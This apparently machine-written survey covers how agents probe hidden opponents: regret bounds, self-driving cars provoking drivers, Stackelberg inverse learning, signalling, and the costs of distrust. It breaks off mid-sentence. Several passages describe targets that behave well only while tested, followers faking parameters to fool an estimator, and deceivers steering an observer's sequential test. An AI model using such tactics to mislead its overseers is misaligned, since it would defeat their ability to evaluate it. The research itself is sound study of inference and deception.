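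Arora and colleagues turned this into a general method for learners that see only the payoffs of the actions they take. The learner repeats each action for a block of rounds longer than the target's memory. If *m* is 5 and a block lasts 50 rounds, the target can react to an earlier action only in the first 4 rounds. Policy regret then grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. But the learner makes fewer comparisons in the same time, so its regret grows faster than it would against a target that didn't react.

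Poland and Hutter let their blocks grow over time, so they don't have to specify in advance how long a reaction lasts. Even against tit for tat, a learner needs at least two rounds to see the benefit of cooperation, since defecting always scores higher in a single round. But their guarantee is weak, because the gap to the best average result shrinks in proportion to *t*<sup>−1/10</sup>, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

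A target with limited memory can still be practically impossible to learn about. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show this for games in which a policy specifies an action for every state and every step of an episode. If the way the target reacts changes over time, the learner may need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the size of the game. Even if the way it reacts stays the same, the target might respond helpfully to just one policy and unhelpfully to all others, like a combination lock. With two actions, five states and four steps, there are about a million fixed policies, and the learner finds out nothing about the rest from each one that fails.

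Assuming that the target is *consistent* rules out such locks. A consistent target responds the same way to any two of the learner's policies in a particular state and step if both prescribe the same action there. In this example, the learner then needs to estimate only 40 responses instead of trying a million policies. Under this assumption, policy regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so 100 times as many episodes lead to only about 10 times as much regret.

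When the target remembers earlier policies, the algorithm uses each exploratory policy for *m* − 1 episodes before collecting data. It also changes policy as rarely as it can, because after each change the target spends another period reacting to earlier policies. The learner must know *m* or an upper limit on it. The algorithm also has to search through every available policy, which is impractical in large games.

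Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested target has good reason to be consistent, because it gains nothing by responding arbitrarily. This holds for a target that simply chooses its best response to the prober's current policy. But a target may gain a lot by cooperating during testing and stopping once the prober relies on the results, which means responding differently to the same policy at different times.

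Arora (2026) gets the same square-root growth in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, where the learner sees only part of what happens, including only part of the target's behaviour. Arora assumes that small changes in the learner's policy cause only small changes in the target's response, and that a short period of observation is enough to tell one set of game rules from another. The learner picks the policy that would do best under the most favourable explanation that still fits its data, and keeps to it for a stretch of episodes. A stretch ends early if the data contradict that explanation. The maximum length of a stretch doubles each time, so a million episodes need only about 20 stretches if none ends early.

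The target's memory adds a loss that grows in proportion to the memory's length but only with the logarithm of the number of episodes, so it matters little over a long period. Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on the square-root growth in general, even against a target with no memory. The method also works against a target that never quite forgets, as long as the influence of past policies fades geometrically. For example, if the influence halves every episode, less than 1% remains after seven episodes.

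### When a slip looks like a test

A target may also react to something the prober never meant to do, such as sending a message late or dropping a tool. Mahadew and Shock study a prisoner's dilemma in which each player's intended action is reversed with a fixed probability, so a defection may be hostile or accidental. Suppose reversals happen 10% of the time and a player is 95% sure that its partner intends to cooperate. After seeing a defection, the player should still think there is a 68% chance that the partner meant to cooperate. If it had been only 80% sure beforehand, that chance would fall to 31%, and retaliation would look reasonable.

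Mahadew and Shock built an agent that makes this inference and compared it with one that takes every action at face value. They report a steady advantage for the first agent against tit for tat. The advantage is probably small, since in the tuning runs the two agents scored within about 0.05 points a round of each other when each used its selected settings. The difference was larger when agents of the same kind played each other. In those tuning runs, pairs that inferred intentions averaged 2.80 points a round at 5% noise, compared with 2.66 for pairs that didn't. At 20% noise, the pairs that inferred intentions did worse, averaging 1.89 points compared with 2.28.

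Cooperation collapsed between 10% and 15% noise, although the agents could still distinguish accidents from hostility. Both planned five rounds ahead. At 10% noise, an agent judged that a cooperative partner had a 61% chance of staying cooperative for all five rounds, but at 15% this fell to 26%. The agent could still forgive two defections out of five, but by then earlier retaliation had often turned its partner hostile. Each agent correctly recognised the other's hostility and retaliated. The agent never fell into such a spiral with tit for tat, because tit for tat's rule didn't change.

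The agents learned about their partners partly by choosing informative actions. When Mahadew and Shock removed the incentive to do so, mutual cooperation with tit for tat stayed at or below 20% at any substantial noise level, compared with 70% at 10% noise for the full agent that inferred intentions. For that agent, cooperation was the more informative action early in the game, so a useful probe doesn't have to provoke the partner. The comparison between the two kinds of agent is not quite even, because only the one that inferred intentions knew the true noise level.

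Noise also changes the value of a test defection. A prober that accidentally defects in 5% of rounds has a 64% chance of triggering a grudger within 20 rounds, even if it never runs a test. It therefore has less to lose by testing than in the noiseless game. A forgiving partner may also excuse a deliberate test as an accident, but its response then reveals less about what it would do if the prober defected regularly.

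### Starting with reactions that wear off

A prober should begin with probes whose effects it can reverse, and use them to find out how long the target remembers. Suppose the partner has a 20% chance of being an unconditional cooperator, a 40% chance of playing tit for tat and a 40% chance of being a grudger. Defecting immediately as a test yields an expected total of about 26 points, while cooperating yields 30, so the prober should cooperate. If it first learned whether the partner forgives, it could cooperate with grudgers and test the rest, for an expected total of 33.4. Learning this is therefore worth up to 3.4 points.

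A minor provocation might show how long the target's memory is. The prober could delay a reply or make a slightly worse offer, return to its usual behaviour, and count the rounds until the target does the same. It should then keep each later probe in place for longer than that, with some margin for error, before trusting the results. Overestimating the target's memory wastes rounds, but underestimating it means mistaking a reaction to the previous probe for a response to the current one.

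Accidents provide similar evidence without another probe. If the target has already forgiven an accidental slip as large as the planned test, the prober has some reason to expect it to forgive the test. The target's reactions to others who provoked it can also help, provided it treats the prober the same way.

None of this evidence can prove that the target will forget. A partner might overlook a late reply but never forgive a broken agreement, or forgive two defections and punish the third forever. The prober should therefore raise the stakes gradually, and at each step consider whether it could accept the loss if the target never returned to its earlier behaviour.

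## Choosing the probe that reveals most

A prober can choose a test most easily when the target acts in its own interest but doesn't try to hide its type. The poacher who considered only the current round was such a target, and his choice of area revealed his type. Most drivers are probably such targets too. A driver who brakes when another car drifts into her lane wants to avoid a crash, and doesn't care what her braking reveals about her. If the prober knows what each type wants, it can predict how each would respond to any probe, and pick the one that would make their responses differ most.

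### Predicting each type's response

Suppose a self-driving car has to estimate whether the driver in the next lane is attentive or distracted, and initially assigns each a probability of one half. The car can hold its lane, drift towards the line, nudge over the line or cut in sharply. The driver then loses 2 points if she brakes and *wd* points if she carries on, where *d* is the danger the manoeuvre creates and *w* is the weight she gives to danger, which is 1 if she is attentive and 0.2 if she is distracted.

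A perfectly consistent driver would always choose the cheaper option. People are less predictable, so designers of probers usually assume *bounded rationality*, which means that a target is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones. In a common version, the probability of each action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its payoff. The probability that the driver brakes is then

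$$p(\text{brake}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wd - 2)}}$$

| Manoeuvre | Danger *d* | Attentive driver brakes | Distracted driver brakes | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the lane | 0 | 12% | 12% | 0 bits |
| Drift towards the line | 3 | 73% | 20% | 0.22 bits |
| Nudge over the line | 6 | 98% | 31% | 0.43 bits |
| Cut in | 20 | nearly 100% | 88% | 0.06 bits |

Cutting in is the strongest provocation but a poor test, because even a distracted driver usually brakes. Nudging creates enough danger to make an attentive driver brake but too little to make most distracted drivers brake. If drivers were perfectly consistent, any danger level between 2 and 10 would separate the two types, and a single test would yield the full bit of information.

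The car also has to weigh the danger of each manoeuvre against the information it expects to gain. It should nudge if it would accept more than about 14 units of danger for one bit of information, and otherwise hold its lane. If it nudges and the driver brakes, the probability that she is attentive rises to 76%, and if she carries on, it falls to 3%. The car then chooses its next manoeuvre using this new probability, which may favour a different one.

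### Probing drivers

In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a simulated self-driving car that chooses its manoeuvres in this way. They first used driving recorded in a simulator to fit a model of what drivers want, such as staying in lane and avoiding other cars. To represent a distracted driver, they reduced the weight on avoiding collisions. For each type of driver, the car predicts the driver's best response to its plan over a short period, as if she could see the plan in advance. It then looks for the plan with the highest information gain, while giving some weight to its ordinary driving goals so that it keeps avoiding collisions.

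The car can steer and accelerate by any amount, so it can't evaluate every possible plan. Instead it improves one plan in small steps, for which it needs to know how a small change in its own action *u*<sub>R</sub> would change the driver's best response *u*<sub>H</sub>. At her best response, the slope of her payoff *R*<sub>H</sub> with respect to her own action is zero, and it must still be zero after she adjusts to the change. When each side has a single action, this means

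$$\frac{du_H}{du_R} = -\,\frac{\partial^2 R_H / \partial u_H\, \partial u_R}{\partial^2 R_H / \partial u_H^2}$$

The numerator measures how much the car's action changes the driver's incentive to act differently, and the denominator measures how quickly her payoff falls as she moves away from her best response. The car can calculate this ratio for each type of driver to find changes to its plan that make the types' responses differ more.

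The resulting plans resembled what a human driver might try. On a motorway, the car nudged into the driver's lane or braked in front of her, and at an intersection it inched forward. A version that learned only from passive observation kept to its lane or waited. This gave attentive and distracted drivers little to react to, and the car sometimes mistook simulated distracted drivers for attentive ones.

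Sadigh and colleagues then tested the car on eight people in a driving simulator, who either paid attention or played a game on a phone. The car assigned an average probability of 66% to "attentive" when they were paying attention and 34% when they were playing. These averages combine the active and passive versions, and the active version did better in both conditions. The reported significance levels are doubtful, because *F* statistics above 1,000 from eight people suggest that the analysis treated many moments of the same drive as separate observations. The car also adapted its probes to what it learned, returning to its own lane or backing out of the intersection when the driver was distracted.

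Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, changed the measure that the car maximises. Their car looks for the plan that would change its current belief most, using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the current belief *p* and the belief *q* that it expects to hold at the end of the plan:

$$D(p, q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}$$

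Here *H* is entropy in bits. The divergence is zero if the two beliefs are the same and can't exceed 1 bit. For the four manoeuvres in the example, its expected value gives the same ranking as information gain, but the two measures can disagree about a single outcome. The aim is to challenge what the car already believes, and a response can do that while making the car less certain. If a response moves the car from 90% confidence in one type to an even split, the car's uncertainty rises by 0.53 bits, but the divergence is still a positive 0.15 bits.

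The first test shows why a passive observer may need such a challenge. A simulated driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second was following the car, which started at 20. A driver stuck behind another car cannot show that she wants to go faster. After 50 seconds, a car that only observed estimated her preferred speed at 19.86 metres per second, and its confidence in that wrong estimate was growing. The probing car, which alternated between five seconds of probing and five of observing, estimated 23.56. Having inferred that she wanted to go faster, it then blocked her until she moved to the fast lane, which raised her speed by 20%.

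In the second test, each car estimated how much space the driver wanted in front of her at 20 metres per second. The probing car estimated 48 metres and the passive one 109. Wang and colleagues compare these figures with an average of 42 metres in real motorway traffic, but the formula that controlled the simulated driver gives 32 metres, so both estimates were too high. The probing car's estimate was much closer, so it could open a smaller gap to let her merge, and cars in the other lane had to adjust their speed 38% less in total.

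Both tests used only simulated drivers, but the car's model of the drivers differed from the model that generated their behaviour. This makes the tests harder than those in which the prober already has the correct model and only has to estimate its parameters. Wang and colleagues assume that driving style stays fixed. Sadigh and colleagues do too, but they note that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a car probes her. They didn't test whether people would accept being probed.

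### Provoking new behaviour without a list of types

The cars in these studies start with a list of types and know what each wants. A prober meeting an unfamiliar target may have no such list. Shu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe*, trained an agent to learn about a target from scratch. One neural network compresses everything the target has done so far into a short list of numbers *m*<sub>t</sub>, and another uses those numbers to predict its next action. The prober's reward at each step is the change in the summary:

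$$r_t = \lVert m_t - m_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

The prober therefore receives more reward when it makes the target change its behaviour. The prediction networks train on the new behaviour as the prober provokes it.

In the simplest of four tasks, the target walks through the nearest gap in a wall. If the gap never moves, an observer sees the same route every time and can't tell whether the target is looking for a gap or just repeating a path. If the prober removes a block from the wall, the target's change of route shows that it was looking for a gap. The other tasks involve opening doors in a maze, joining coloured blocks and sorting numbers.

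Shu and colleagues trained each prober in a single setting where only the objects' positions or colours varied. They then had the learned copy of the target do the task alone in new settings. The table shows how often the copy succeeded.

| Source of training data | Passing the wall | Maze | Joining blocks | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 11% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Random interference | 13% | 0% | 23% | 80% |
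| Trained prober | 71% | 36% | 43% | 82% |

In the maze, where a useful test takes several steps, only the copy learned by the trained prober ever succeeded. The prober learned to place a door in the target's way, and later to time two doors so that the target had to go back for another tool. In the sorting task, random interference worked nearly as well as the trained prober, since changing any number gives the target a new list to sort.

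The prober also learned to get in the target's way, because it earns reward whenever the target has to change its plan. As a result, the target finished its task within the time limit less often. The reward does not penalise this. It also differs from information gain, because the prober earns it for any change in the target's behaviour, even one it could have predicted. Shu and colleagues assume that the target always reveals its skills and intentions truthfully, and their targets were simple programs that found the shortest route or sorted numbers by a fixed rule.

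### Leaders and followers

Other researchers study the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move and responds. *Inverse learning* means working out a player's goals from its behaviour in a game, and it is *active* when the leader chooses its moves to learn those goals.

Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, give the leader a list of possible follower types and have it choose the path for which the two most similar types would respond most differently. For movement along a line, the leader solves

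$$\max_{u}\ \min_{i<j}\ \sum_t \left(\xi_t^i - \xi_t^j\right)^2 \left(\frac{1}{\Lambda_t^i} + \frac{1}{\Lambda_t^j}\right)$$

where *u* is the leader's series of inputs, ξ is the average position it predicts for a follower of type *i* or *j* at time *t*, and Λ is the variance around that position. A gap between two types counts for more when their movements are less noisy. Concentrating on the closest pair prevents the leader from choosing a path that separates most types well but leaves two of them indistinguishable. A drawback is that the formula takes no account of the leader's current belief, so the leader may go on trying to separate types that it has already ruled out.

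In one of their simulations, the leader controls three rovers and wants to know which of them the follower is chasing. The optimised plan sends the three in different directions. Over 100 runs, the leader's error was typically orders of magnitude smaller than when the rovers moved at random. In the other simulation, a driving assistant suggests a route to a driver who may follow the suggested speed, or drive slower or faster than it by 5% in one direction of travel and 15% in the other. The optimised suggestions had a clear advantage only after the first six seconds, partly because the edges of the road limited what the assistant could suggest.

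Random movement is a weak baseline, because a leader that only pursues its own goals may learn more. In one of the chases that Palafox and colleagues simulated, an evader that only tried to escape learned the pursuer's goal better than one that moved at random. They suggest that good escape routes also happened to be informative.

A leader can also learn without a list of types by estimating the numbers in the follower's cost function. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the leader chooses actions that maximise *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes when the unknown number changes. The smallest variance an unbiased estimate can have is one divided by the Fisher information. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the true values. In a second version, the leader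 also counts its own costs. When costs are quadratic, its play converges on what it would do if it knew the follower's costs, and in simulations active exploration sped up this convergence.

### Estimating a hidden scale

*Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (Hu, Ralston and colleagues, 2025) analyses a leader that has a job to do and one unknown number to estimate. The leader moves along a line from time 0 to time *T*. The follower sees the leader's whole path *x*<sup>L</sup> before moving, then tries to stay at *M* times the leader's position. With *M* = 1 it retraces the leader's path, and with *M* = 0.5 it stays half as far out. The leader knows everything about how the follower moves and what it wants except *M* and how much it randomises. The leader might represent a defender trying to learn a possibly hostile vehicle's intentions from how it follows.

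The follower minimises

$$J^F = \mathbb{E}\int_0^T \Big[\tfrac12 Q_F\,(M x_t^L - X_t^F)^2 + \tfrac12 R_F\, y_t^2 - \lambda_F H(\pi_t)\Big]\, dt$$

where *X*<sup>F</sup> is its position and π is the probability distribution from which it draws its control *y*, such as a velocity. *H* is again entropy, here calculated with natural logarithms. The first term penalises distance from the scaled path, the second penalises effort, and the third rewards unpredictability, which makes the follower randomise.

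The leader's job is to stay close to a required path *F*(*t*) without using too much control *u*:

$$J_{\text{task}}^L = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T \left(\frac{Q_L}{2}\left(X_t^L - F(t)\right)^2 + \frac{R_L}{2}u_t^2\right) dt + \frac{Q_{L,T}}{2}\left(X_T^L - F(T)\right)^2\right]$$

To this it adds an incentive to learn. It minimises either of

$$J_{\text{task}}^L - \lambda_L\, I(M) \qquad \text{or} \qquad J_{\text{task}}^L + \lambda_L \operatorname{Var}(\hat{M})$$

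where *I*(*M*) is the Fisher information about *M*, $\hat{M}$ is the leader's eventual estimate, and λ<sub>L</sub> sets how much performance it will give up to improve that estimate.

The leader first works out how a follower with any given *M* would move. The follower's best response leads to

$$dX_t^F = -kM g(t)\, dt + f(t)\, X_t^F\, dt + \sigma_F\, dW_t, \qquad g(t) = -Q_F \int_t^T e^{\int_t^s f(v)\,dv}\, x_s^L\, ds$$

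Here *k* is *B*<sub>F</sub>²/*R*<sub>F</sub>, *B*<sub>F</sub> is how strongly the follower's control moves it, σ<sub>F</sub>*dW* is random noise, and *f* is a function the leader can calculate without knowing *M*. The function *g* is a weighted sum over the rest of the leader's path, which matters because the follower has seen where the leader went next. *M* affects the follower's movement only by multiplying *g*.

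After watching the follower, the leader chooses the value of *M* under which the observed movement was most probable. This *maximum likelihood estimator* is

$$\hat{M} = \frac{\int_0^T g(t)\,\big[f(t)\, X_t^F\, dt - dX_t^F\big]}{k\int_0^T g(t)^2\, dt}$$

It works like the slope of a regression line. The leader subtracts the movement it can explain without *M*, then finds the multiple of *g* that best fits the rest. The estimate is correct on average, and its Fisher information is

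$$I(M) = \frac{k^2}{\sigma_F^2}\; \mathbb{E}\int_0^T g(t)^2\, dt$$

The leader therefore learns more by moving further from zero. If it stayed at zero, *M* times its position would be zero whatever *M* is, so all followers would behave alike. Doubling every position on its path quadruples the information and halves the standard error. The true value of *M* doesn't appear in the formula, so the leader can plan the whole path in advance and has no reason to change the plan as its estimate improves.

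### The price of a better estimate

In the simulations, the required path is a small wave that rises and falls by 0.1, and the true *M* is 1. The table shows what happened as the leader gave more weight to the task relative to learning. The last column follows from the Fisher information.

| Weight on task ÷ weight on learning | Fisher information | Smallest possible standard error from one run |
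|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.146 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.112 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 8 |
| 25 | 0.004 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 32 |

The leader learns almost nothing at the bottom of the table, where it follows its required path closely. It obtains about 146 times as much information at the top, where it strays from the path. Even then, one run barely narrows down *M*, because the standard error is 2.6 and the true value is 1. The leader would need about 700 such runs to bring the standard error down to 0.1, if each began from the same position.

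Hu and colleagues also simulate up to 30 runs in a row, with the leader combining the estimates and giving more weight to the more informative runs. A stronger incentive to learn reduced the error by several orders of magnitude, while without any incentive the error was still high after 30 runs. The improvement is probably so large because each run starts where the last one ended, so the leader can keep moving outwards.

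The two ways of rewarding information, penalising variance and rewarding Fisher information, need very different weights, so a designer can't reuse a weight from one for the other. To obtain about the same Fisher information from both, Hu and colleagues set λ<sub>L</sub> to 0.0000001 for the variance penalty and 0.65 for the Fisher information reward. Raising the first weight a hundredfold had about the same effect as raising the second to 1.13. Rewarding Fisher information took slightly less control effort for the same result and gave a nearly explicit formula for the best path, whereas penalising variance required a neural network to approximate it.

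### When the right model costs more

A leader that has correctly identified its follower may still do worse than one that is wrong about it. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) gives a five-round example in which the leader announces a plan, the follower responds to it, and the leader makes a new plan after three rounds. A leader that knew how the follower would respond had a total cost of 1,493.9. A leader that wrongly thought effort mattered little to the follower had a total cost of 1,390.6, about 7% lower.

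The mistaken leader announced that it would do less, so the follower did more of the work in the early rounds. If both leaders had kept to their original plans, the one with the correct model could not have done worse than the mistaken one, because its plan was the best available over all five rounds. Changing the plan halfway removed that guarantee. The same problem can arise when the players react to the current situation instead of announcing a plan, because a leader that decides one step at a time can't commit to its later moves.

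A controller operating a machine never has this problem, because the machine doesn't respond to the controller's plans. The effect is also an exception. In simulations where the follower tracked, avoided or ignored the leader, with 1,000 encounters for each setting, the correct model came closest to the lowest cost on average. Wrong models sometimes did better when the follower was tracking or avoiding the leader, but their average cost was much higher.

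### If the follower knows what the leader wants

Hu and colleagues assume that the follower knows the leader is there but doesn't know that the leader is trying to estimate *M*. They describe the follower's random choices as an attempt to hide its intentions, but these choices don't help hide them. In their continuous-time model, independent random choices average out over even the shortest interval, so the follower's path doesn't depend on how much it randomises.

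A follower that knew the leader's aim could hide much more effectively by moving as if *M* had another value, *M*′. The leader's estimator would then centre on *M*′, with the same variance as if the follower were honest. If the true value were 1 and the follower acted as if it were 0.5, more runs would only make the leader more certain of 0.5. The leader would also have left its required path to collect false information.

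What would this cost the follower? From the equations above, one can work out that pretending raises its own cost by

$$\frac{k}{2}\,(M' - M)^2 \int_0^T g(t)^2\, dt$$

The same integral determines the Fisher information, so a path that reveals more about an honest follower also increases the loss from pretending. In the most informative of the simulated settings, however, the follower would lose only about 0.0002 by acting as if *M* were 0.5 instead of 1, compared with 0.0025 by being 0.1 away from its preferred position for the whole run. Even a small benefit from misleading the leader would therefore make pretending worthwhile.

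Ward and colleagues also leave out deceptive followers, and both groups name deception as future work. Until a method accounts for deception, a prober can rely on these estimates only if the target doesn't know what the prober is trying to learn, or has nothing to gain by misleading it. The first condition is hard to maintain because the leader often has no other reason to take the most informative path.

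## What a probe tells the target about the prober

If a follower can find no other reason for its leader's detour, it may conclude that the leader is studying it. The shape of the detour may also show what the leader wants to know.

What the target learns depends on the probe. A manager who recounts the till after every shift shows that she doesn't trust the cashier. A buyer who asks what a car of this age normally costs shows that he doesn't know, so the seller can ask for more. A hacker who tests which ports on a server are open shows where he may attack.

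### When an action reveals a type

Michael Spence worked out in 1973 when an action can reveal a hidden type. In his model, a worker's productivity is either 1 or 2, and employers can't tell which. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but *y* units of it cost a productive worker *y*/2 and an unproductive worker *y*. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Earning the extra 1 in pay then costs a productive worker 0.75 and an unproductive worker 1.5, so only productive workers study, and employers can treat education as evidence of productivity. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would work. If education cost both types the same, both would study or neither would, and employers would learn nothing from it.

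Probers differ mostly in what they expect to gain from a check. Suppose a check takes any prober 1 unit of time. A suspicious prober expects it to save 4 units by catching a cheat, while a trusting one expects to save only half a unit. Only the suspicious prober has a reason to check, so a target that sees a check can infer suspicion. A prober would usually prefer to hide its suspicion, unlike Spence's workers, who study to be recognised.

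A target may also mistake a prober's random exploration for deliberate strategy and react to it, as Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues (2012) point out in *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games*. They therefore built an agent whose exploration sends a useful signal. It plays a three-player game in which two players can gain at the third's expense, but only if they coordinate without talking. While it learns, the agent gets extra reward for reaching situations in which another player follows its lead, which encourages it to behave predictably enough to follow. It outscored every program from a tournament of the game, though the ranking alone doesn't show how much the signalling contributed.

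### What a check reveals, and what it costs to hide it

Suppose a target thinks there is a 30% chance that the prober is suspicious. Suspicious probers check 80% of the time, since they are sometimes too busy, and trusting ones check 10% of the time out of habit. When the target sees a check, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{suspicious} \mid \text{check}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.24}{0.31} \approx 77\%$$

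If the target sees no check, its belief falls to 9%. On average, the target gains 0.35 bits of information about the prober just by noticing whether a check took place.

The prober can cut this to zero by announcing a schedule under which both types check 31% of the time. The total number of checks stays the same, but the target's belief stays at 30% whether or not it sees one. However, the schedule shifts checks from suspicious probers, who need them, to trusting ones, who don't. With the values above, a check is worth a net 3 units to a suspicious prober and −0.5 to a trusting one.

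| | Each type checks as it likes | Announced schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious probers check | 80% | 31% |
| Trusting probers check | 10% | 31% |
| Target's belief in suspicion after a check | 77% | 30% |
| Target's belief in suspicion after no check | 9% | 30% |
| Net value of checks per 100 encounters | 68.5 | 17 |

The prober therefore loses about half a unit per encounter by using the schedule. If it can make more checks, it would do better to check every time. Checking every time also reveals nothing, and it earns 55 units per 100 encounters, so the loss falls to 13.5.

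Whether the schedule is worth using depends on how the target reacts to suspicion. The target's average belief that the prober is suspicious is 30% with or without the schedule, because the rise after a check and the fall after no check balance out. If the target cooperates less in exact proportion to this belief, the prober gains nothing by hiding its type. The schedule helps when strong suspicion does disproportionate damage. Suppose the target walks away whenever it thinks the prober is more likely suspicious than not. Without a schedule, it leaves in 31 of every 100 encounters, so the 31% schedule is worth using if the prober loses more than about 1.7 units from each departure.

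The prober also has to adopt the schedule before it has any grounds for suspicion. Otherwise the target can use the prober's willingness to accept the schedule to infer whether the prober is suspicious. A suspicious prober will always want to add a few checks, so a public lottery or an outside auditor must pick which encounters to test.

### How people respond to distrust

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) shows that signs of distrust can change what people do. In the experiment, each pair of participants had a principal, whose role was like an employer's, and an agent. The agent chose how much to contribute, up to a maximum of 120. Contributing cost the agent and benefited the principal. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20, depending on the version of the experiment.

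A purely selfish agent would contribute the minimum, so a principal who expected selfishness would always impose one. But most agents contributed less when the principal imposed a minimum, and principals earned more by leaving the choice free. This difference was statistically significant with a minimum of 5 or 10, but not with 20. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

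A higher minimum might do less damage because it leaves resentful agents less room to cut their contributions. Suppose 70% of agents would freely contribute 30 and the rest nothing, for an average of 21. The principal then imposes a minimum of 5, 10 or 20. If the agents resent all three equally and contribute only what is required, the average falls to 5, 10 or 20.

The effect is probably weaker than the original experiment suggested. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants. The results largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these costs were usually too small to cancel out what the principal gained from the minimum.

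Their participants also answered the original study's questionnaire about how motivated they would be in imagined work situations, and those answers did match the original results. To find out why, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues ran the game with another 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose. This time the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits. People apparently punish distrust more readily when it costs them nothing, so a prober that asks targets how they would feel about a test will probably overestimate how much they would act on that feeling.

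These results apply only partly to probing. Some of the reaction may have been to losing a choice, since a minimum restricts what the agent can do, which many checks don't. The principal also learns very little by setting a minimum, because it prevents the selfish agents from showing how little they would have given.

### Earning trust by not looking

If a check can reveal distrust, declining to check might build trust. In 2015, Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak analysed a case of this that they called *cooperating without looking*. In each round, one player decides whether to cooperate with a partner or betray them. The temptation to betray varies, and the player can look at how large it is before deciding. The partner sees whether the player looked and what the player did, then stays or leaves.

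Suppose cooperation gives the player and the partner 1 point each per round, and the relationship has a 90% chance of continuing after each round, so it is worth 10 points to each. Betrayal gives the player 2 points in 80% of rounds and 20 points in the other 20%. When betrayed, the partner loses 10 points and then leaves.

A player who looks at the temptation will cooperate when it is 2 and betray when it is 20, because the relationship is worth only 10. The partner can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points a round from such a player, and so prefers to leave. A player who doesn't look faces an average temptation of 5.6 points, which is less than 10, and so cooperates every time. The partner can therefore safely stay with a player who never looks, and leave as soon as the player does. If the partner does this, a player who looks gains 5.6 points on average but loses a relationship worth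 10.

Changing the numbers shows what this arrangement needs:

- If the large temptation were 8 points, the player would cooperate even after seeing it, so the partner would have no reason to mind.
- If it were 50 points, the average temptation would be 11.6, and the player would betray without looking.
- If betrayal cost the partner only 2 points, the partner would earn 0.4 points a round from a player who looks, and would put up with it.

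The partner must also be able to see whether the player looked. Otherwise the player would look in secret, and the partner would have no reason to trust a player who appeared not to look. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak found that the behaviour can also emerge through learning or evolution, without anyone working out these conditions.

The player in this model declines to learn how much it would gain from betrayal, so the model applies best to probes that would reveal a chance to exploit the target. One example is a test defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which shows whether the prober could defect forever without retaliation. The argument doesn't apply to questions whose answers help both sides, such as which delivery date suits the target.

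### Reconnaissance that the other side can watch

In a conflict, the prober has no trust to lose, but it can reveal its plans. A hacker who scans a network learns about the servers, and monitoring software may show the defender which ones he scanned. The defender usually has to guess what the hacker found out.

*Strategic Inference with a Single Private Sample* (Miehling, Dong and colleagues, 2019) studies the guessing part of this problem. An attacker chooses between target a, which yields 1 with a probability *p* that the attacker doesn't know, and target b, which always yields 0.5. The attacker first sees one random result from target a. The defender knows *p* but doesn't see that result. Both then choose a target at the same time, and if they choose the same one, the attacker incurs a penalty of, say, 0.1.

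The game has three possible equilibria in which neither side randomises. If the attacker was already confident that a is good, it attacks a whatever it sees, and the defender guards a. If it was confident that a is bad, both choose b. Between these extremes, the attacker attacks a after a success and b after a failure, and the defender guards a whenever *p* is above one half.

The defender can do well in the third case without seeing the result, because it knows how likely each result was. If *p* is 0.8, the attacker sees a success and attacks target *a* 80% of the time, so a defender at *a* meets it that often. If the attacker starts with no idea of *p*, so that every value is equally likely, the defender chooses the right target 75% of the time on average. With that starting belief, the attacker has to randomise instead of simply following its observation once the penalty exceeds one third.

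An attacker that accounts for the defender's reasoning may avoid the target it thinks is more likely to yield a reward. Suppose it believes that a has a 55% chance of yielding a reward, and is 90% sure that the defender will guard a. Attacking a is then worth 0.55 − 0.09 = 0.46, while attacking b is worth 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49. Evidence that a target is good is worth less to the attacker when the defender can predict that the attacker has seen it.

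The attacker in this model receives its observation automatically and does not choose what to scan. Miehling and colleagues leave that choice for future work, noting that the model would become a signalling game if the defender could see the choice but not the result. An attacker could then scan every server equally often. Like the fixed schedule of checks, this would hide the attacker's intentions, but it would require many scans the attacker had no other use for.

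### Deceiving an observer that runs a test

A target that knows someone is watching can also shape what the observer sees. *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Ralston and colleagues, 2025) models a deceiver that has to keep its velocity close to a required value while an observer sees only its position. The deceiver can add an extra push β along its line of motion, which changes its speed instantly. The push doesn't help it keep to the required velocity, so an honest target would leave β at zero.

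The deceiver imagines that the observer is running a *sequential test* between two explanations. One is that the target is just doing its job. The other is that it is adding a particular pattern, such as an oscillation, which the deceiver wants the observer to believe in. In a sequential test, the observer keeps a running score. Each new observation adds the logarithm of how much more likely it is under the second explanation than under the first, and the observer reaches a verdict once the score is high or low enough. If the pattern is *f*(*t*) times the position *Y*, and σ measures the noise in the position, the expected score at the end is

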